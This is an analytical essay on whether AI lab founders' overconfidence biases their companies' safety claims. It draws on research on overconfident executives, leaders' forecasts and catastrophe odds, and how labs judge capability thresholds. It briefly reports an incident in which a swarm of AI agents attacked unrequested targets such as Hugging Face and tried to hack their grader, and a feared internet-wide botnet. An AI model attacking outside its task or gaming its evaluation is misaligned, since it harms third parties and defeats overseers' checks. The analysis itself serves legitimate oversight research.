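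Hogarth and Karelaia dispute this interpretation. When a market has room for only a few people and the ranking is random, it makes sense to stay out. Someone with even a rough idea that she is good at quizzes has a better reason to enter, so extra entry in the skill rounds need not be a mistake. The result may also depend on gender, since six of the eight original sessions had only male players. Danková and Servátka recruited 59 men and 59 women and found very weak evidence of extra entry in the skill rounds. Players who had volunteered for a test of skill entered less. A second experiment, with an addition task, found neither effect.

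Other research suggests that people crowd into contests that look easy. The Association for Psychological Science's *The Kryptonite of Smart Decisions?* describes an experiment in which Cain, Moore and Haran gave 160 people an easy quiz and a hard one, and let them choose which score to enter in a competition. Only 53 chose the hard quiz, although half of the participants were offered twice the prize for it. This fits Moore and Healy's finding that people tend to overrate themselves relative to others on easy tasks.

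Most people can also reasonably think themselves better than average, as Benoît and Dubra argued in *Apparent Overconfidence* (2011). Suppose that 50 companies are careful, with a 10% chance of an accident each year, and 50 are careless, with a 50% chance, but none knows which kind it is. After a year, 45 careful companies and 25 careless ones have had no accident. Each of these 70 can work out that it has a 64% chance (45 in 70) of being careful. So 70 of the 100 companies can correctly conclude that they are probably in the safer half, even though 25 of the 70 are not.

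The probabilities still have to average out. In the example, the 70 companies without an accident put their chance of being careful at 64%, and the other 30 put theirs at 17%, for an average of 50%. Benoît and Dubra's argument could therefore explain why most of the new business owners whom Cooper and colleagues surveyed gave their own firm better odds than similar firms, but not why their average odds for their own firms were also higher. In *Does the Better-Than-Average Effect Show That People Are Overconfident?* (2015), Benoît, Dubra and Don Moore found experimental evidence of overconfidence that rational updating could not explain, at least in people who cared only about money.

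### From the founder's belief to the staff's report

A founder can influence a safety document without editing it, because she influences who joins the company and writes it. In Van den Steen's *Organizational Beliefs and Managerial Vision* (2005), a manager with strong beliefs about the right course of action attracts employees who share them. Suppose people from the population in the first example join a company only if they put the chance of a safe outcome at 70% or more. About a quarter of them would be willing to join, and the average estimate in that group would be 79%. A founder whose own estimate is 87% might take their views as independent confirmation, although the true figure is 60%. Hiring can also select for pessimism, if a safety team recruits people because they are worried about the technology.

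Leaders also decide what question the staff must answer. Suppose testers try 20 times to get a model to do something dangerous, and fail every time. They have found no evidence of danger, but they can't rule out that one attempt in ten would succeed, since such a model would still resist all 20 attempts 12% of the time. A report could accurately present this result as reassuring or as inconclusive, depending on which question the staff were asked.

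A deadline then limits how much evidence the staff can gather. Assuming the attempts are independent, the testers would need 29 failed attempts in a row to bring that 12% below 5%. If they have time for only 20 before launch, they cannot meet the stricter standard, however honest they are. A leader who expects the tests to go well has less reason to allow extra time.

Some employees will still disagree with the leader, who can then try to persuade them or use her authority. Van den Steen's *Authority versus Persuasion* (2008) analyses this choice. An analyst she overrules still disagrees and may say so to an outside reviewer who interviews him. If she persuades him instead, the reviewer will hear only agreement, even if his original objection was right.

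Colleagues can discourage dissent as well. In *Birds of a Feather*, Van den Steen and Li (2020) argue that shared beliefs give rise to social norms, which people may enforce even when they privately disagree with them. An analyst with private doubts about a safety case might therefore criticise a colleague for raising the same doubts, and the team can produce a unanimous report even though several members had reservations.

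Managers also control much of what employees learn about their own performance. *Rationally misplaced confidence* (Lemoine, 2024) shows that managers can get more effort from employees by designing feedback that makes them overconfident on average, even if the employees interpret it rationally. A company that announces every successful safety test to all its staff, but discusses near misses only in a small group, might unintentionally make its staff overconfident in a similar way.

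These accounts of hiring, dissent and feedback are mainly theoretical. They make it plausible that a founder's optimism influences the staff's conclusions, but they do not measure how much.

### Crashes, injuries and recalls

Finance studies link overconfident leaders to rare, severe losses. *CEO Overconfidence and Stock Price Crash Risk* (Kim, Wang and Zhang, 2016) found that companies with overconfident chief executives were more likely to suffer sudden share price collapses, especially if the chief executive dominated the top management team. The paper suggests that such leaders explain away bad news and keep failing projects going until the losses come out all at once. *CEO Overconfidence and Financial Crisis* (Ho, Huang and colleagues, 2016) found that banks with overconfident chief executives were more likely to loosen lending standards before a crisis and generally had larger increases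 in loan defaults during it.

The evidence on physical harm is less direct. *Earnings Expectations and Employee Safety* (Caskey and Ozel, 2017) found higher injury rates at companies that only just met or beat analysts' profit forecasts. *Throwing Caution to the Wind* (Wowak, Mannor and Wowak, 2015) linked stock option pay for chief executives to more product safety problems, although the link was weaker for founders. Both studies concern incentives. A leader who judged the risks correctly might still cut corners to reach a profit target, so neither study shows that overconfidence causes accidents.

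### Four causes of a wrong safety claim

Suppose a company says its filter misses 1% of dangerous requests, when it misses 5%. The leaders may have been honestly overconfident. They may have believed the lower figure because they wanted it to be true, which psychologists call motivated reasoning. They may have known the figure was too low and published it anyway. Or the test may have been too easy, so that anyone who relied on it would have made the same mistake.

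Deliberate understatement means the company's leaders privately believe the risk is worse than they publish. Good evidence of this would be internal messages, or an early draft with a higher risk estimate that was later lowered for no technical reason. Training the leaders to make better estimates would not help, because they already have a better estimate. Penalties for false statements, protection for whistleblowers and outside access to internal records would help.

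If poor measurement caused the wrong figure, outsiders with no stake in the result should get the same figure from the same test, and a harder test should correct it. Over many claims, random measurement errors would also make some safeguards look worse than they are. But a test that is always too easy only makes safeguards look better, so a one-sided record does not prove that the leaders were biased. The remedy for poor measurement is better testing and monitoring of how the filter performs in use.

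Honest overconfidence and motivated reasoning are harder to tell apart, because in both cases the leaders believe what they publish. *Optimal Expectations* (Brunnermeier and Parker, 2005) gives a reason why people might hold overly hopeful beliefs. Hope feels good immediately, while a small bias does little damage, because a choice close to the best one is nearly as good. Suppose a bias of b points gives a person 6b units of pleasure but loses her b² units through worse decisions. She is best off with a bias of 3 points, which gives her 18 units and loses her 9. If two thirds of the loss falls on other people, her best bias rises to 9 points. By this reasoning, wishful thinking should be worse when much of the harm would fall on outsiders.

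Motivated reasoning should vary with what people stand to gain. One could test this by giving a lab's assessors identical test results, telling half of them that the model is their own company's and the other half that it is a rival's, and comparing their ratings. If they are more lenient towards their own company's model, they are probably favouring it, though they might also have good reasons to trust their own safeguards more. Huffman and colleagues found that the managers they studied had flattering memories, which they consider consistent with motivated belief. Labs could reduce this bias by having people with no stake in the outcome make the judgement and by setting the pass mark before anyone sees the results.

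Honest overconfidence should also appear where people have nothing to gain, as it did when finance chiefs gave overly narrow ranges for the stock market. The company can compare its estimates with similar past cases, correct for the selection effects described above, and record its forecasts. It could also try debiasing its leaders.

The same claim may have more than one cause. For example, a leader's overconfidence leads to poor measurement if she is so sure the filter works that she sees no need to pay for a harder test. Investigators can also be misled if they study only the claims that failed. In Hogarth and Karelaia's simulations of the more difficult markets, every entrant who failed had overestimated her skill, even though the population was unbiased. To find out whether a company is systematically overconfident, investigators also need to examine the claims that held up and the projects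 it cancelled as too dangerous.

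## Whether AI lab leaders fit the pattern

The research on founders suggests that founders of AI companies will expect too much of their companies and be too sure of their estimates. It is less clear whether they will also think their companies are safer than rivals. Five founders have said enough in public for a rough test: Sam Altman of OpenAI, Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind, Elon Musk of xAI and Mark Zuckerberg of Meta. All five have made forecasts with dates, and some have also given odds that AI will cause a catastrophe.

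### Forecasts and outcomes

| Forecast | Deadline | Outcome by December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Musk, April 2019: over a million Tesla robotaxis on the road | End of 2020 | Missed. Tesla first offered paid rides in June 2025, with an employee in each car |
| Altman, January 2025: AI agents may "join the workforce" and materially change what companies produce | End of 2025 | Partly true in programming, but too vague to score |
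| Hassabis, January 2025: the first drugs designed with AI by his company Isomorphic Labs enter clinical trials | End of 2025 | Missed. He later gave the end of 2026 as the target |
| Amodei, March 2025: AI writes 90% of code | September 2025 | Missed, probably by some months |
| Amodei, March 2025: Anthropic's models may become able to help unskilled people make biological weapons | End of 2025 | Anthropic could not rule this out in May 2025 and added safeguards |
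| Zuckerberg, April 2025: AI does perhaps half the development on one project | April 2026 | Probably true |
| Amodei, March 2025: models match Nobel Prize winners in many fields (70–80% confident) | Roughly 2027 to 2029 | Still open |

Musk was the furthest off. He had said in 2016 that a Tesla would drive itself from Los Angeles to New York by the end of 2017, and he was no more cautious in 2019 after missing that date.

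Amodei's forecast about code has been scrutinized most closely. At a Council on Foreign Relations event, he said AI would be writing 90% of the code in three to six months, and that in twelve months "we may be in a world" where it wrote essentially all of it. Six months later, according to ITPro's *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei's prediction about AI in software development*, nothing like this had happened across the industry. In *Is 90% of code at Anthropic being written by AIs?* (October 2025), the AI safety group Redwood Research read the forecast more generously, as a claim about Anthropic alone, and still judged it false. AI was writing about 50% of the lines that Anthropic merged into its shared code, although a few teams were near 90%.

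This was a fairly small error. Redwood Research took "three to six months" to mean a best guess of four and a half, which implies about a 65% chance of success within six months. The analyst had expected the forecast to fail, and reckoned that he had given the actual outcome slightly more than twice the probability that Amodei had. He now expected the forecast to come true between nine and fifteen months after Amodei made it. In March 2026, a year after the forecast, *Claim Chowder*, a check on old predictions by the technology blog Daring Fireball, called the forecast "too facile" but said that AI might well be writing 90% of new lines of code. Amodei's June 2026 essay, *Policy on the AI Exponential*, put AI's share at "most of the code at major AI companies". That also makes it likely that Zuckerberg's more modest forecast, reported in Michigan Public's *Tech CEOs say the era of 'code by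 AI' is here* (2025), came true, though it is not direct evidence about his project.

Redwood Research was more troubled by what Amodei said afterwards. He told an interviewer that the prediction was "absolutely true" within Anthropic, then, when pressed, said it was true "on many teams", "not uniformly". The managers studied by Huffman and colleagues also recalled their past results as better than they were, but Amodei also had a commercial reason to exaggerate. Redwood Research advised giving little weight to his offhand remarks, but still trusted precise claims in Anthropic's system cards, the technical documents that accompany new models, because those claims go through more checks. An executive's offhand remarks are therefore an imperfect guide to what the company will publish about safety.

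All three clear misses in the table came from expecting something too soon, partly because of how the leaders phrased their forecasts. A prediction that something will happen by a certain date is wrong only if the event comes late. It still counts as right if the event comes much earlier than the forecaster expected, so a list of such predictions can hardly reveal anyone who underestimated the pace of progress.

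Forecasts with probabilities can show both errors. In 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute, a nonprofit, ran a tournament for subject experts and superforecasters (people with outstanding records of predicting world events). One question was when AI would reach gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for the best school-age mathematicians. The superforecasters' median answer was 2035 and the experts' was 2030. AI systems from OpenAI and Google DeepMind did it in July 2025. The superforecasters had given only a 2.3% chance of this by 2025, and the experts 8.6%. Both groups expected it much too late, but the experts did better, having given it nearly four times the probability that the superforecasters did.

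The leaders have tended to expect too much too soon, while skilled outsiders have expected too little. The two groups answered different questions, so their overall calibration can't be compared, but a typical superforecaster's view of AI progress would not obviously have been more accurate than Amodei's. The institute also found no clear link between how well people had predicted near-term events and how likely they thought a catastrophe was. A good record of predicting AI progress in code or mathematics is therefore not enough to decide whose estimate of catastrophe to believe.

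### Stated odds of catastrophe

Several lab leaders have said that their technology could end in disaster, which a simple optimist would not say. *Making Sense of the Death Race*, an online supplement to Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, collects some of their statements. Amodei put the chance that something goes "quite catastrophically wrong on the scale of human civilization" at 10% to 25%. Shane Legg, a co-founder of Google DeepMind, put the chance of human extinction within a year of roughly human-level AI at "Maybe 5%, maybe 50%". Shortly before he co-founded OpenAI, Altman called superhuman machine intelligence probably the greatest threat to humanity's existence. Musk has given odds of 10% to 20%, though in 2025 he also said that AI would most likely be good for humanity.

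These figures are higher than those of outside forecasters. In the 2022 tournament, the median superforecaster gave a 2.1% chance that AI would kill at least a tenth of humanity within a five-year period by 2100, and the median AI expert gave 12%. The numbers are only roughly comparable, because Amodei's wording is looser and could cover disasters that kill fewer people. Still, he is clearly not playing down the technology's overall danger.

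Yudkowsky and Soares, who expect superhuman AI to kill everyone, think such figures are still too optimistic. They compare the figures to a first-time bridge builder's promise that there is "maybe" a 20% chance of trouble. They note that real bridge engineers aim for a chance of serious structural failure below 1 in 100,000 over fifty years. The comparison is a good reason to consider a 10% risk unacceptable, but it does not show that the true risk is higher.

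Their argument about selection is more directly relevant to the estimates. They recall that some people in 2015 already thought controlling a superhuman AI might be as hard as launching a rocket, and that "None of them founded OpenAI." So a founder who says 20% can sound gloomy to the public and still be more hopeful than most people who have studied the question.

Yudkowsky and Soares also suspect that some leaders repeat the figures without really believing them. This is hard to test, but it matters because a leader who says 20% in an interview but feels the number is closer to 1% will make decisions based on the 1%.

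### A dangerous field and a safe company

Amodei's high odds for the field can be consistent with Anthropic's ratings of its own models, which have ranged from "very low" to "low". They differ partly because the ratings cover existing models, while the odds are for much more powerful future ones. But even for the same period, a leader can think without contradiction that the field is dangerous and his own company is not.

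Suppose five labs are each building a powerful system. One leader puts the chance of catastrophe at 1% for his own lab and 5% for each of the other four. If the risks are independent, he should put the chance that at least one lab causes a catastrophe at:

1 − 0.99 × 0.95⁴ ≈ 19%

The leader of one of the five labs can tell an interviewer that the overall risk is 19% and sign a report that calls his own company's risk very low, without contradicting himself. But if all five leaders reason in the same way, each puts his own lab's risk at 1% and every other lab's at 5%. They cannot all be right, since at most one lab can be safer than all the others.

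Amodei thinks the risk varies so much between labs because the chance of losing control of a model depends on how carefully its developers train it, how well they can see what is happening inside it, and whether they are willing to hold it back. In November 2026, he rejected the idea that building AI is like rolling dice with a fixed probability of disaster.

The blogger Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, objects that Amodei asserts this more than he argues for it. Mowshowitz accepts that safeguards solve most problems with today's systems, but thinks even Anthropic's best practices are far from adequate for superhuman ones. If the labs share a problem that none can solve, being careful helps much less. Suppose the methods they all use have a 10% chance of failing and causing a catastrophe at any lab that relies on them. Then every lab's risk is at least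 10%, and the leader who gave his own company 1% would have underestimated its risk by a factor of at least ten.

Anthropic also argues that a careful company can make the world safer by joining a dangerous race. Lawfare quotes the company calling its strategy "a calculated bet". Anthropic reasons that if powerful AI is coming anyway, it is better to have developers who care about safety at the front. Amodei calls this a "race to the top". When a job candidate chooses Anthropic because of a responsible practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down why, and he says those companies then almost always take more interest in the practice.

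The bet's success depends on how rivals respond. In the example, four labs with a 5% risk each create a total risk of 18.5%, and adding a fifth with a 1% risk raises it to 19.4%. If the newcomer's example leads each rival to cut its risk to 4%, the total falls to 15.9%. If competition instead makes each rival hurry and raises its risk to 6%, the total becomes 22.7%. Mowshowitz thinks that Anthropic encourages both responses, and Amodei concedes that being ahead speeds up the whole field. A founder who overrates his influence on rivals could therefore increase the danger even if he is right about his own company.

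### Signs of overplacement

Several leading labs exist partly because their founders did not trust another lab. In a 2015 email that later became public through a lawsuit, Altman told Musk that if AI was coming anyway, it would be good for someone other than Google to build it first. They co-founded OpenAI that year. According to Lawfare, Amodei later left OpenAI because he feared that it did not take the downsides of AI seriously enough. Musk started xAI in 2023 after years of criticising OpenAI, and Ilya Sutskever, another OpenAI co-founder, left to start Safe Superintelligence.

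Anthropic's belief that it is safer than its rivals has some outside support. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risk, graded seven companies' safety practices in July 2025 and gave Anthropic the highest mark, a C+. OpenAI got a C, Google DeepMind a C−, and xAI and Meta each a D. But a C+ is still a low grade, and it rates Anthropic's practices rather than the chance of a catastrophe, so it doesn't show that the company is safe.

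There is more specific evidence that people at Anthropic have thought too highly of the company. Redwood Research describes two misconceptions among Anthropic employees: that the company would not push the frontier of AI capabilities, and that it would not impose large risks because it would follow its Responsible Scaling Policy. According to Redwood's article, parts of the leadership knew such beliefs were false and did not correct them. *Artificial Guarantees*, by the campaign group ControlAI, contrasts the first belief with Anthropic's announcement that Claude 3.5 Sonnet "raises the industry bar for intelligence". The second belief became harder to hold in February 2026, when Anthropic dropped its commitment to pause if it lacked the required safeguards.

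*Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reproduces a list of complaints about Anthropic by the critic Nathan Calvin. The list includes Anthropic's remark that "you can't do safety from second place". Amodei agreed that the company could have handled this and some of the other items better. He has since written that a company can lead a race to the top without being first, though less powerfully.

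None of this measures overplacement as directly as the survey by Cooper and colleagues, in which owners rated both their own firm and similar ones. In an equivalent test, each leader would estimate the chance that his own lab causes a catastrophe in the next five years, and the chance that each rival does. If all five leaders gave their own lab the lowest number, at least four would be wrong about which lab is safest.

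### "We Must Pace the Frontier"

Amodei made his most prominent warning on 12 September 2026 in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, which called on AI companies to improve their models more slowly. In 2023, he had thought a slowdown made little sense, when the models were too weak to teach researchers much about the dangers of stronger ones. He now argued that an extra year or two of safety research could greatly reduce the risk.

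Amodei gave two reasons for changing his mind. The first was that AI had been advancing much faster since the summer, mainly because AI systems were increasingly helping to build their successors. The second was an incident that alarmed him, in which a swarm of OpenAI's agents, AI programs that act on their own, attacked targets nobody had asked them to attack, including Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The agents also tried to hack the system grading them. Amodei feared that in six to twelve months a more capable swarm could take over the internet with a persistent botnet, a network of hijacked computers, and potentially cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

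His plan had three parts. AI companies would give outside evaluators access like that of employees, which Anthropic committed to do immediately. Companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and limits on the pace of progress, with help from their governments where the law made this difficult. Democratic governments would also seek agreements with authoritarian ones. Berkowitz (2026) reported in *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* that the four biggest labs endorsed a slower pace within nine hours.

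There is a good case that Amodei meant what he wrote. Two months earlier, 1,386 employees of leading AI companies had signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), which asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools needed to slow automated AI research. Many of the signatories probably own shares in their companies, but the statement seems unlikely to be one chief executive's publicity. Amodei has also listed decisions that he says cost Anthropic money, such as delaying the model Mythos, filtering biology questions strictly and refusing to sell to companies based in China. Mowshowitz agrees these were expensive, but thinks Anthropic had little choice in several cases.

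Others regard the warnings as advertising. Trent (2026) writes of Anthropic's marketing department in *Pace the Frontier, Own the Referee*: "It is called 'existential risk'". Quartz had already described an earlier warning by Amodei, from January 2026, as partly "a positioning statement". Warning that a system could take over the internet does imply that it is a powerful product. But Trent also reports that an Anthropic researcher, Jacob Coxon, had resigned days before the essay, saying that the people building these systems "earnestly believe" that AI could kill everyone by the end of the decade. Someone who resigns in protest is probably not trying to promote the company. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment work at Anthropic, agreed with Coxon and put his own estimate above 10% within ten years.

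A more substantial criticism is that the proposals would help Anthropic. Karpf believes that Amodei is sincere, but argues that Amodei wants the government to require everyone to do the testing and auditing that Anthropic already does (*Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, 2026). Karpf also notes that Amodei was "not worried enough to delay going public". According to ABC News' *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (2026), OpenAI said that it would not go public that year while it continued its safety work. David Sacks, formerly President Trump's chief adviser on AI, told the labs to slow down without asking for anything in return (Constantin, *Trump's former AI czar tells Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down*, 2026). He wanted companies to be disciplined by liability for harmful products rather than by a system of government approval.

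Anthropic's behaviour since then gives some support to both sides. In October, someone leaked a draft bill that Anthropic had shared with Congress. By Calvin's account, the bill would have overridden significant parts of state law and made it very hard for the federal government to block a dangerous system. In November, after criticism of the bill, Amodei wrote that states should be free to go further than federal law in most areas, and that complying with the law should not protect companies from being sued. A company that only wanted convenient rules would be unlikely to ask for those terms, although it is easy to ask for them in an essay when Congress may never adopt them.

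Amodei could also be sincere and wrong. Sacks told CBS News that the fear of AI was "becoming a panic" (*It's up to AI developers to ensure their tech is safe*, 2026). If Amodei overestimates how quickly AI will improve, as his forecast about code suggests, his warning about botnets could be a false alarm. His botnet forecast falls due between March and September 2027. If no such botnet appears by then, he may have been wrong, or the labs may have slowed down or improved their safeguards in time.

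In the same essay, Amodei warned against treating the Hugging Face attack as one company's failure, because similar incidents had happened across the industry, including at Anthropic. He asked every leading developer to act as if the incident had been its own. This is some evidence that he does not think Anthropic is immune to its rivals' problems, although he described the other incidents as less severe.

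### How much five leaders can show

Five people are too few to establish a general tendency. If each leader were equally likely to be more or less optimistic than other people with the same knowledge, four or more of the five would be more optimistic 19% of the time by chance. The leaders also work on similar technology, read the same research and respond to one another, so their forecasts are not independent.

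The leaders' fame further biases the sample because journalists repeat bold forecasts more than dull ones. The "90% of the code" forecast gets years of attention, while Amodei's correct warning about biological weapons gets much less. The leaders are also survivors, like the founders of large listed companies. Nobody checks the old predictions of people who bet just as confidently on other approaches and lost. Comparing the five leaders with one another cannot show whether hired chief executives would have done better, because all five are founders.

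The forecast record is therefore weak evidence that lab leaders expect too much too soon, and almost no evidence about whether they underestimate danger. Their conflicting beliefs about whose lab is safer are more informative, because the conflict doesn't depend on sample size. If two founders each believe their own lab is the safer one, at least one of them is wrong, and greater confidence in their own staff won't help them find out which.

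## How labs judge whether a model has crossed a danger threshold

A company's decision about whether a model has crossed a capability threshold can determine which safeguards the model gets, while a chief executive's forecast in an interview need not lead to any action. To make the decision, the company defines the dangerous ability, tests the model for it, allows for any ability the testers failed to elicit, sets a safety margin, and then judges whether the model has crossed the threshold.

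In a hypothetical example, a lab wants to know whether its model could help an amateur make a toxin. It sets the threshold at raising the amateur's chance of success from 5% to 25%. Nobody can safely run that experiment in full, so the testers use a written exam on laboratory work, on which human experts average 60%. The model scores 45%, and the testers estimate that better tools and instructions would raise this to 50%. The lab had set its warning level at 55%, a little below the expert average, in case the exam misses something. The model stays under that level, so the lab releases it with ordinary safeguards.

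Someone who expects the model to be safe can bias every step toward that conclusion without falsifying anything. She might set the threshold at 25% when a colleague would have said 15%. She might assume that a model which scores below the experts is little use to an amateur, although nobody has checked. She might allow 5 points for elicitation when a more determined team would have gained 15, enough to take the model past the alarm level. She might keep the margin small because she trusts the exam, and treat a score just under the line as a clear pass. Each choice is defensible, but the errors add up if they all make the model look safer.

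### What testers fail to bring out

How testers draw out a model's abilities can affect its score more than which model they test. In 2025, Anthropic tested two of its models on part of RE-Bench, a set of AI research tasks. Claude Sonnet 3.6 scored 0.21 and its successor, Sonnet 3.7, scored 0.24. METR had earlier got a score of 0.51 from Sonnet 3.6 on the same tasks. The gap between METR's and Anthropic's scores for Sonnet 3.6 was ten times the gap between the two models in Anthropic's tests.

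The gap was larger for Meta, whose model's score on one set of hacking tests rose from 5% to 100% when other researchers repeated the tests with better elicitation. Meta was right that the model was not dangerous, but its tests had not shown that.

A model's score also depends on how many attempts it gets. Google DeepMind first reported a score of about 0.15 on its only test of AI research ability, allowing one attempt at each task. Recalculated to allow several attempts, the score was about 0.72. The higher figure is often closer to real use, since people can run a model repeatedly and keep the best answer. A model that solves a task 15% of the time has a 73% chance of solving it at least once in eight independent tries.

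Nearly all of these errors make a model look less capable than it is. Careless testers can easily miss an ability, but they will rarely credit a model with one it lacks unless the answers have leaked into its training data. Running more tests of the same quality therefore does not cancel out the error.

Labs must still interpret the results of a well-run test. In 2025, OpenAI reported that several biology tests indicated its models were "on the cusp" of giving novices meaningful help with known biological threats, which would have crossed its threshold for high risk. It judged that o3 was still below that threshold. On three of the four tests of knowledge and troubleshooting that OpenAI published, o3 matched or substantially beat human experts. On the fourth, o3 did so well that OpenAI called the test nearly saturated, meaning that scores were too close to the maximum to separate strong models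 from stronger ones.

The ruling could still have been right. Making a weapon takes practical skill, and a model with expert-level knowledge may not be able to teach that skill to a beginner. But OpenAI did not make such an argument or say what scores would have led it to rule differently.

Google DeepMind judged that Gemini 2.5 Pro lacked dangerous abilities in chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons because it did not yet "consistently or completely enable progress through key bottleneck stages". The company published results from six multiple-choice tests but no human scores for comparison, so readers could not tell whether the company thought the model was weaker than an expert, or thought it was safe even if it was stronger.

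Critics complained in 2025 that reports like these mostly fail to support the companies' conclusions, because they rarely explain what result would have led to a different one. If a lab would have called its model safe at a score of either 40% or 80%, the score had no influence on the verdict, and readers learn only what the lab already believed. One reply was that companies have no reason to volunteer more information, but outsiders can at least test the models on sale. They can't test a model that a company keeps for its own use.

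### Sixteen colleagues and Claude Opus 4.6

In February 2026, Anthropic concluded that Claude Opus 4.6 could not automate AI research. Most of its tests of autonomous work were already saturated, so it relied mainly on a survey of 16 of its own staff. METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* examines that survey in detail.

The most important question was whether Opus 4.6 could replace an entry-level Anthropic researcher within three months, given modest improvements to the software around it. The three months served as the safety margin. The lowest available answer was "Unlikely within 3 mo (<50% chance)". Someone who put the chance at 2% would have ticked the same box as someone who put it at 45%, so even if all sixteen respondents had chosen it, the result could not have shown that the chance was low.

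At first, five of the 16 gave a higher answer. If the 16 were a random sample of the company's researchers, the share of all its researchers who would have done the same could be from about 11% to 59%. Anthropic contacted the five and later said that they had either been thinking of an easier or different threshold or had become more doubtful about the model on reflection.

One of the five never directly answered the question as Anthropic meant it. Anthropic told METR that this person "was clearly answering something different", and wrote in its risk report that no participant believed the model met the threshold. In the original version of its review, METR objected that Anthropic had counted a missing answer as a no. The accurate result was 15 people below 50% and one who gave no direct answer, and METR expected Anthropic to correct the wording.

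Checking only the worrying answers biases the results even if nobody applies pressure. Suppose two people misread the question and answer too high, while two others misread it and answer too low. A manager who contacts only those with high answers will correct the first two mistakes and leave the other two. METR saw summaries of the follow-ups and had no reason to think that Anthropic had pushed anyone hard, but noted that people may feel more pressure to give a reassuring answer in a conversation than on a form.

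The wording of the survey form could bias answers in the same direction. Its opening line described the survey as one of the main inputs for "ruling out or in" the next safety level. The table with the main question covered abilities that an entry-level researcher would have and "that we don't expect to see in the next 3 months". METR thought this wording might lead staff to understate the model. It rated the wording, the follow-ups and the small sample as minor issues, and the missing low-probability options as a significant one.

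People who honestly expected the answer to be no could have introduced all of these faults. The faults are what one would expect if whoever wrote the survey questions had the conclusion in mind, but they do not show that a founder influenced the survey.

### How well people judge what AI does for them

METR also doubted that staff could answer accurately, because of a randomised trial it had run in 2025. Sixteen experienced programmers worked through 246 tasks on open-source projects they knew well, and METR randomly allowed or barred AI tools for each task. Beforehand, the programmers expected AI to cut the time they needed by 24%. Afterwards, they believed it had cut their time by 20%, but the tasks had taken 19% longer with AI.

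Models have improved a great deal since then. Newer data mentioned in METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) indicate that AI was probably making programmers faster by that time, though the effect was hard to measure because many no longer wanted to do tasks without it. The slowdown finding is therefore out of date. The size of the misjudgement is still a warning, because the programmers were wrong about work they had just finished, while Anthropic's staff had to predict what a new model could do with tools that did not exist yet.

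However, the programmers in the trial overestimated how much the AI helped them. If Anthropic's staff likewise overrated Opus 4.6, their final answers are more reassuring than they look. The trial is good evidence that people misjudge AI's help, but not that the survey made the model look weaker than it was. The case for that rests on the survey's wording and the follow-ups.

The same doubt had come up about an earlier model. In a discussion started by the user wunan on the online forum LessWrong, a quoted post said that Anthropic's research tests were close to saturation and that heavy users reported a median twofold speed-up. A participant replied that METR's trial made the reported speed-up hard to believe.

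METR agreed with Anthropic that the risk of a catastrophe from Opus 4.6 automating research was very low, but said it would probably have disagreed based on the evidence in the original risk report alone. Unpublished material from Anthropic, including examples of the model's mistakes, helped persuade METR. It also relied on its own tests and on the lack of any credible report, after months of use, that the model had automated a field of research.

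Anthropic could not have known in February what would happen in those months. Its ruling was probably right, but it rested on weak evidence, so it is a poor guide to the next ruling, when the model will be stronger. METR recommended a larger sample, neutral wording, an option such as "<1% chance", and measures that respond earlier, such as how quickly the company's algorithms are becoming more efficient.

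### The threshold changes

Anthropic has also changed its criterion. For the survey, the threshold was a model that could replace an entry-level researcher. The February risk report instead argued that Opus 4.6 could not fully automate the activities needed for research in key fields. METR objected that this overlooked a danger short of full automation. It said progress could still speed up enormously if AI systems wrote all the code, ran all the experiments and analysed all the results while people only chose the direction.

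The policy that took effect in July 2026 covers that possibility. Under it, it is enough for a model to be able to replace the whole research staff, rather than just one beginner, or for the pace of AI progress to double. According to Zinner, the doubling counts only if automation, as opposed to more staff or computing power, plausibly accounts for a substantial part of it, and if the trend seems likely to accelerate progress even more if it continues.

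A company that rewrites a threshold as its models approach it invites suspicion, because the people who set the new threshold know roughly where the models stand. Anthropic's changes did not simply help it avoid crossing a threshold, though. It says that Claude Mythos 5.2 does not seem close to meeting the standard of replacing its whole research staff, but it declared the standard of doubled progress met within about four months. The February change to its policy may have made that declaration easier. The company no longer promises to pause when it lacks the required safeguards, which gives it less reason to deny that a model has crossed the threshold.

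The new wording still leaves much to judgement. Anthropic compares its current pace both with the pace it would expect without much help from AI and with the fastest extended progress it had seen before such help. Suppose an index rose 10 points in an ordinary earlier year, 14 in the best earlier year and 20 in the latest year. The latest pace is double that of the ordinary year but only 43% faster than that of the best year.

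### Just under two

Anthropic had to apply the new wording in August 2026, a month after it took effect. According to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns as Claude Models Show Early Signs* (2026), the company said publicly that AI was significantly speeding up its research, but that it did not yet believe the pace had doubled.

The private version of the report was less definite. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) describes a central estimate just below two, which Anthropic thought more likely to be too high than too low. But Anthropic added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". Brinsa and Zinner both report that METR calculated an implied acceleration of 1.97 from figures in the private version. METR thought telling the public "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

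"Less than two" accurately reported the central estimate. But that estimate was 1.97, only 1.5% below the threshold of 2, and nobody can measure the pace of research that precisely. A reader of the public version would have thought the company was safely below the threshold, even though the company itself considered it plausible that it had crossed it.

This differs from ordinary overprecision because the people who made the estimate had recorded their doubts, which appeared in the private report but not the public one. Anthropic may have wanted to protect commercial secrets, keep the report simple or reassure readers, and the two texts alone don't show which. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, Mowshowitz makes the related complaint that Anthropic concedes versions of his objections at several points in the August report without changing its conclusions.

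The public verdict may still have been correct. METR said in November that the mid-July models had plausibly crossed the threshold, but according to Zinner, most of the relevant researchers at both METR and Anthropic leaned towards thinking they had not.

By October the evidence for a doubling was stronger. In *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR judged that Anthropic's models were probably getting better at clearly defined tasks at about double their earlier pace, which it measured between March 2024 and October 2025. METR would not have been surprised if the true figure were 1.3 times or 3 times. The assessment draws on internal data, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) summarises the findings.

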